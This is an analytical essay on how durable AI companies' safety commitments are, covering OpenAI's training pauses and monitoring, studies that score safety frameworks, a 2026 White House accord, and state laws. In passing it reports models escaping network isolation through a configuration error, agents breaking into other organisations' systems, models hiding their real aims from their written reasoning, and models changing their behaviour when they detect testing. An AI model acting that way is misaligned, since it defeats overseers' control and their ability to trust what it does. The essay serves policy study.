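### What OpenAI changed afterwards

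OpenAI used to monitor only the work it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Automated systems look for suspicious activity, such as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting it. If the alarm is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they don't, they should pause the activity.

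Part of this monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reveal what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce this problem.

IT之家 reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI removed live internet access from the environments where it trains its most advanced models. In September, a research model still used a configuration error to get around this isolation. OpenAI has also built a system that can cut off a model's output in any research project within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

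On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company described safety cases as part of its process and accepted that they would slow its releases.

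Most of these measures therefore appeared in blog posts before OpenAI had finished rewriting its framework. The company could presumably drop a measure without revising any formal policy, unless the new framework includes it.

### Staff doubts in November

On 24 November Axios reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, employees said the companies' unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and some might never reach the public. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has announced a general halt.

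OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, a week before the Axios report. The employees' doubts concern later models, so this release doesn't show that OpenAI ignored them. But if the doubts are justified, OpenAI may soon face a much more expensive decision than any it made in the summer. During the summer pauses it could repair its systems and then carry on, but a finished model that it can never sell would earn nothing.

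In the essay where it mentioned the cost of its September pause, OpenAI also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. This promise requires no sacrifice until OpenAI believes it could build such a system but couldn't control it. The company also wants shared standards, so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

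### Promises with a number or a date

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the research team, that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, after both team leaders resigned.

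The pledge is closest to a lapse, because OpenAI didn't say how outsiders could verify its use of the computing power and the team that was supposed to do the research no longer exists. OpenAI could still argue that it has time, since the four years don't end until July 2027. Keeping the promise should also have become easier, because a fifth of the computing power the company had in 2023 is a small part of what it uses now.

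Google was late with a promise that cost much less. In 2023 it told the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, which was fairly thin, about three weeks later. Google described the March version as experimental, but people were already using it. In the same year, xAI took about six months to complete a safety framework it had promised to finish within three. Both companies eventually delivered, so these promises count as kept late.

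### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Google's promise was one of eight that the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, help people recognise AI-generated material, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

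A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies technically met most of the commitments, though often minimally. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are among the most important flaws in a chatbot. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether a model could copy itself, although the commitments listed this danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-replication.

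Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had promised to test its models and did so, but it apparently left itself little room to act on a bad result.

### Three attempts to score the companies

Three groups have since tried to assess companies' safety promises more systematically. Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the text of published safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety work more broadly in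 its July 2026 AI Safety Index (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Criteria | 30 | 65 | 37 |
| Evidence | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | Safety frameworks | Policies, research, news reports and a survey |
| Typical result | Average of 53 percent | Median of 18 percent | Best grade C+, with three companies failing |
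| Best company | OpenAI (83 percent) | Anthropic (34 percent) | Anthropic (C+) |
| Worst result | Apple (13 percent) | Cohere (8 percent) | Failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |

#### Evidence that companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own publications showed that it met the indicator. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored highest, with at least 60 percent each: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

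A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences against theft secret, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing reports. Some signatories also barely develop their own models, so the commitment to protect model weights may not have suited them. The 53 percent average therefore probably underestimates the share of commitments that companies kept.

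It could also overstate the quality of what they did. OpenAI had the highest score for a period that included its one-week test of GPT-4o, because a hurried test counts the same as a careful one on a yes-or-no indicator.

The study provides little evidence about durability because it scored each company only once. A practice that began in 2023 and one that was about to end in 2025 would have earned the same point. It also can't show which practices companies would have adopted without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, describing what they have done for each commitment and whether it is new.

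#### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared each framework with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

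The median of 18 percent can't be compared directly with the average in Wang and colleagues' study, because it measures the quality of companies' written frameworks, not whether companies follow them. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still score 18 percent.

Vague wording makes a promise more likely to last, because a company that only said it "may consider" a pause never has to withdraw anything. The chemical industry's code lasted partly for this reason. Several AI companies also measure the risk from their models against the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lead the whole industry to lower its standards without any company breaking its own rules.

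The researchers calculated that a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, by adopting the best practice that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. This undermines the argument that stronger frameworks are impossible, but not the argument that they are too expensive, because each company may have promised only what it found easy. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor costs little compared with delaying a model, so competition is a poor explanation for this gap.

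The study found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without giving a clear reason. It also found that outsiders often can't tell a sensible update from a retreat, because companies don't always publish a list of changes. Its scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

#### Whether promises have become weaker

The AI Safety Index provides the most direct evidence on whether the promises last. Its seven reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models reached specified danger thresholds.

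These were also the four highest-ranked companies in the index. Lower-ranked companies have not necessarily kept their promises better, since some may have made no clear commitment to pause in the first place. A company's rank is therefore a poor guide to whether its commitments will last. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers criticised it for retreating. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but it was one of four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, so its fall may partly reflect a lack of information.

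The reviewers are not neutral. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of the same view. Mistral, a French developer, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since customers then add their own safety controls. This objection has little bearing on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' published policies and which fits the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI described above.

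Four leading developers weakened the same kind of promise within about three years, which suggests that they face a common pressure, probably competition. Some may still pause, as OpenAI announced its first training pause the month after the index came out. But the written commitments now tell readers less about what the companies will do.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the AI chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump also signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

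The accord has four main points, which The Tribune quotes. Each company promises to have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
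4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Models from some of the companies had recently done the kind of hacking mentioned in the first point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

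The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding." National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The agreement also doesn't specify what the auditors must test or who they should be, so a company can choose a friendly auditor and give it a narrow task. The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a company that broke its commitments. However, Duball points out that Trump did not mention the commission when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

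The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them, because outside auditors will now examine each company's controls. But the auditors will report to the board committee, and the four points include no promise to publish the reports, so the public may learn no more than it did before.

The signatories set their first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, as companies "will aim" to have a committee meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it is too early to say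 whether the companies are complying.

The clearest sign of progress so far comes from OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on the project, the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

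OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in a report by the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics). None of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial conversation.

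OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen access over time. That is reasonable for a first attempt, though Altman could have promised less. The four projects also concentrate on alignment and monitoring. As OpenAI describes them, none covers the biological and chemical threats in the accord's first point, so the company will probably need other auditors for those.

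## What the lasting measures had in common, and which of it AI frameworks have

The six companies that signed the White House accord should each have an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, but auditors alone don't make a measure last. The soy traders abandoned their moratorium even though they had stronger checks, with satellites covering nearly all the soy fields in the Amazon.

The table puts the cases from other industries next to two of Anthropic's measures, one dropped and one kept. The cost entries are rough judgements, because few companies publish what their promises cost.

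| Measure | Cost to the company | Who checked | Penalty for breaking it | Competitors outside it | Source of pressure | Years in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets for 2020 | Varied | The companies | Almost none | Many | Investors and press, weakly | Over 3 | Mostly kept, many lapsed |
| Banks' net-zero alliance | Low until membership became a political risk | Outside validators | Removal | Many | UN for, US officials against | 4.5 | Close to hollow, then diluted and repealed |
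| Responsible Care | Low, since firms set their own goals | Companies, then auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused up to 2000 | Some | Public anger after Bhopal, threat of laws | 38 | In force, close to hollow on pollution |
| INPO | Moderate | INPO's inspectors | Dearer insurance, peer pressure, the regulator | None | Shared liability, federal regulator | 47 | Kept |
| Automatic brakes | Fairly low | Companies, with figures published by name | Bad publicity | Hardly any | Regulator and insurers | 7 | Kept on light vehicles |
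| Bangladesh accord | High, though factories did most repairs | Independent inspectors | Arbitration | Many | Unions and campaigners | 13 | Partly kept, often late, renewed |
| Distillers' broadcast ban | Low at first, high from about 1979 | Anyone with a radio or television | Very little | All brewers and winemakers | Congress and broadcasters | 60 | Repealed |
| Soy moratorium | Low until states withdrew tax breaks | Working group with satellite maps | Loss of European customers | Few | Customers for, Brazilian states against | 19 | Repealed |
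| Antibiotic-free chicken | Moderate | Regulators and competitors | Lawsuits over false labels | Many | Customers | 6 (Tyson), 10 (Chick-fil-A) | Diluted |
| Cage-free eggs | Low per egg, higher for grocers | Campaign groups | Public campaigns | Many | Campaign groups, state laws | About 10 | Kept by many restaurants, diluted by most big grocers |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Possibly very high, never tested | Anthropic | Bad publicity | All other developers | Mainly Anthropic itself | 2.4 | Repealed |
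| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Moderate | Anthropic, with a yearly outside check | Bad publicity, small fines | Some | Mainly Anthropic itself | 1.5 | Kept |

### Comparing the features

Cost fits the outcomes best, if we count it when the measure came under pressure rather than when the company announced it. Carmakers could meet the braking pledge fairly cheaply, and chemical firms decided for themselves how much to spend under Responsible Care. The distillers kept their advertising ban for four decades, while few stations would have sold them airtime anyway. The soy traders left in the same month that staying began to cost them their tax breaks. The Bangladesh accord is the main exception, though only a partial one. The brands have renewed it several times even though the repairs were expensive, but factory owners had to carry out most of those repairs.

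How easily a company could leave also mattered. INPO's members risk their insurance if they resign, and brands in the Bangladesh accord could not leave before their term ended. Tyson would have faced lawsuits for putting a false label on its chicken, but it was free to change the label. The braking pledge is evidence against this point, since any carmaker could have withdrawn with only some bad press, and none did. The pledge's end date may have helped, since companies owed nothing more after it.

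Outside checks seem to be better at preventing silent lapses than at preventing open withdrawals. Hardly anybody followed up on the 2020 climate targets, and 320 companies dropped theirs without saying so. Anyone with a television could see whether distillers were keeping to their advertising ban, but the distillers still openly abandoned it.

The cases give mixed support to the expectation that a measure lasts longer if it covers nearly the whole industry. INPO and the braking pledge fit it, as does the distillers' ban, which left brewers free to advertise. But the soy moratorium collapsed even though it covered about 90 percent of purchases, and the Bangladesh accord has lasted 13 years although Walmart and Gap stayed out.

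The banks and the soy traders, by contrast, made their promises under pressure from campaigners, and then officials with more power over them pressed them to withdraw. Anthropic is an exception so far, having kept its limits on military use despite the Pentagon's penalty.

INPO, Responsible Care and the Bangladesh accord all began after an industrial disaster, and all three are still in force. But a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient. The carmakers kept their pledge without one, and the Tazreen fire didn't lead any other brand to sign.

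Ten industry cases are too few to separate this many explanations. INPO, for example, has almost every favourable feature, so its survival doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Evidence from larger samples

Two studies of American factories provide evidence from far more companies. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested which facilities improved after promising to police their own compliance with environmental law. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

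Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the promises weren't made under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

AI developers meet the second condition reasonably well, since they wrote their first frameworks before any law required them. They don't yet meet the first, because no American regulator inspects them as closely as the NRC inspects reactors.

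The other study is about what remains of a voluntary measure after it ends. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, in which firms pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The EPA invited more than 8,000 firms, and almost 1,200 joined. It promised not to penalise firms that refused or fell short. When the programme closed in 1995, the EPA reported that participants had cut their releases by 51 percent and other firms by 38 percent.

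In the conference paper *Is there Life after Death?*, Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016) followed about 20,000 factories until 2013. They compared changes in emissions since 1988–1990 at participating and non-participating factories, controlling for inspections, local air quality and membership of Responsible Care. The table shows their estimates of how much the programme reduced participants' toxicity-weighted emissions.

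| Period | The 17 chemicals in the programme | Other reported chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 25 percent | 10 percent |
| 1996–2004 | 33 percent | 26 percent |
| 2005–2013 | 28 percent | 58 percent |

The differences between periods in the middle column are not statistically significant, so participants seem to have kept their gains on the 17 chemicals after 1995 without adding much to them.

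The size of the effect is very uncertain. A second method, based on the EPA's invitations to the first 600 firms, gave a cut of 66 percent during the programme and more than 90 percent afterwards, which is hard to believe. A third method gave much smaller effects, though Hoang and colleagues warn that it may be biased. The last column of the table also raises some doubt, because by the final period participants had improved most on chemicals they had never promised to cut. Better equipment and management may have reduced these chemicals as a side benefit, but participating factories may also have been changing for other reasons, such as moving production abroad.

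The most likely reason the gains lasted is that firms had changed how they made things. During the programme, participating factories each adopted on average about 0.6 more changes that prevent pollution at its source, such as new processes or raw materials, than they otherwise would have. This effect later faded, but a factory that has replaced a toxic solvent has little reason to switch back. Egg farmers who have paid for cage-free barns likewise have little reason to return to cages.

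If this also holds for AI, measures a developer has already built, such as Anthropic's tighter controls on staff computers, are the most likely to outlast a framework. Monitoring is less likely to last, because it uses extra computing power for as long as it runs. A pause leaves nothing in place that would make the next one cheaper.

### What the new laws require

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the AI frameworks into legal duties. The European Union has done something similar through a code of practice that developers can use to show compliance with its AI Act. The California column follows the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York column is based on National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois law, SB 315, has similar requirements and also takes effect at the start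 of 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025, optional |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk |
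| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

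SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, models that only staff use, and theft of model weights. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines under the law.

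In California, SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to publish a framework and not follow it, or to let a published rule lapse without telling anyone, but the company can still weaken or repeal a rule openly. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be good. Tyson weakened its own commitment when it changed its label, and SB 53 would let an AI company do the same.

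Anthropic has gone further in separating its promises from its legal duties. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. This document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic uses it to comply with the law, so the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against weak AI safety policies, but anyone can check that both documents exist.

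Even the duty to follow a framework depends on how clearly the company wrote it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher cites two outside critics who thought the wording was clear.

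xAI had an exact rule and still found a way around it. In August 2025 its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. It argued that the rule did not cover a model for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a court could face the same sort of argument today.

The fines are also small. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. A breach that counted as many violations would cost more, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. Still, a fine of this size would hardly persuade a company to delay an important model.

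New York originally set its maximum fines ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature cut them before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But New York is building more capacity to enforce its law. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the oversight office review the frameworks that companies submit.

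The RAISE Act also lets the office write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For now, companies in New York decide what their frameworks say, as they do in California. If the office has the power to set minimum standards and uses it, it could make weakening a framework much harder.

The EU code comes closest to restoring the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Its signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves and can still loosen them, but they must explain their reasoning to a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release. The code's weakness is that a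 company can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show compliance with the AI Act in another way.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

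None of the administration's later moves has been a statute either, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, so SB 53 remains in force. New York is going ahead with the RAISE Act.

The pressure has still had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. The White House called a Utah bill on AI safety plans "unfixable," and the bill died in the state senate even though it had passed a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AI developers therefore face some risk that officials will turn against safety rules, as Brazilian states turned against the soy moratorium.

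Congress may instead strengthen the rules. A draft bill in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether large developers were following their safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants the act to override only weaker state laws.

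*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The length of any freeze also matters. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

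### Auditors, insurers, investors and staff

Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from the start of 2027, and the White House accord also calls for outside assessors. Responsible Care's record suggests that audits achieve little if they only check whether a company has procedures. Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework requires so little. Audits should help more where a company has made an exact promise, such as testing every new model before staff use it.

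AI differs most from nuclear power in its insurance. Nuclear operators are partly liable for each other's accidents, but no American law makes OpenAI pay for an accident at Anthropic. Such a law would give each company a direct financial reason to care about the other's safeguards, and their insurers might insist on inspections. AI developers do share a reputation, but a shared reputation was not enough to make chemical firms cut pollution faster.

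Investors probably won't do much to enforce the frameworks. Share prices barely reacted when companies missed climate targets or when banks left their alliance. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, so investors don't necessarily punish caution either. But one day of trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

Employees may be more effective. At Peach Bottom, contract engineers alerted the regulator after managers had ignored them. SB 53 gives some employees of AI companies a similar route. Companies may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. Staff in other jobs must rely on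 California's general whistleblower law.

Such reports work best when a company is breaking a rule. An employee who thinks a lawful revision is dangerous can argue against it or resign, but the attorney general may have no rule to enforce.

### Could AI have its own INPO?

An AI version of INPO would need private inspectors with enough expertise to find problems and a regulator that could act on them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system along these lines. As Gallagher describes it, the government would choose the safety outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. She compares this to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

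Competition between these bodies could be a weakness because developers might choose the most lenient one, whereas nuclear operators have only INPO. The government would therefore have to inspect the private regulators closely, which would require much of the same expertise.

A purely voluntary version would face other obstacles, because AI companies guard their secrets from each other and antitrust law limits how they can punish a member. King, in a Tuck School of Business article on self-regulation, suggests that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Sharing test methods probably carries little antitrust risk. An agreement among the leading developers to stop training new models would carry more, because it would restrict what they offer customers. Brazil's competition agency objected to the soy moratorium for a related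 reason.

A law could avoid much of this problem. If Congress required the waiting period that Amodei wants, companies wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves, and no American developer could gain by refusing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI moves much faster than the other industries. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years, whereas even the banks' alliance lasted four and a half. This looks bad for AI frameworks, but part of the difference may be legitimate because Anthropic wrote its first policy for dangers nobody had yet seen. It therefore had more reason to revise its rules than a carmaker that had promised to fit a known kind of brake.

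AI developers also compete for a larger prize. Distillers lost customers to beer over many years and could still hope to win them back. An AI developer may believe that if it falls a few months behind, it will lose its place among the leaders for good. If so, a penalty large enough to discipline clothing brands or carmakers would have little effect on it.

Breaches are harder to identify in AI. A carmaker has either fitted the brakes or not, but Anthropic's own experts could not agree on whether its models had crossed a threshold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. INPO had a milder version of this problem at Peach Bottom, where the operators' colleagues knew what happened when no inspector was present,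 whereas there may be nobody who knows how an AI model behaves when it isn't being tested.

Most of the strongest schemes also followed a disaster, and AI has not yet had one on the scale of Bhopal or Rana Plaza. Developers might accept much tighter rules after such an event. OpenAI's behaviour supports this to some extent, since it began stopping research runs immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But waiting for a disaster to bring better rules would be dangerous, because the first one with AI could be far worse than an accident at one factory or reactor.

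AI also has the advantage of few leading developers, which by Olson's argument should make free riding easier to prevent. This helps less if the competitors they fear most are outside the agreement. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has not signed the White House accord, so the signatories must compete with a company it does not cover, somewhat as the distillers did with the brewers.

AI companies also employ many people who joined partly because they worry about the technology. A developer that breaks a safety promise risks losing researchers it can't easily replace, and few soy traders or grocers faced this risk. Anthropic still dropped its commitment to pause, perhaps because many of its staff also believe the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers.
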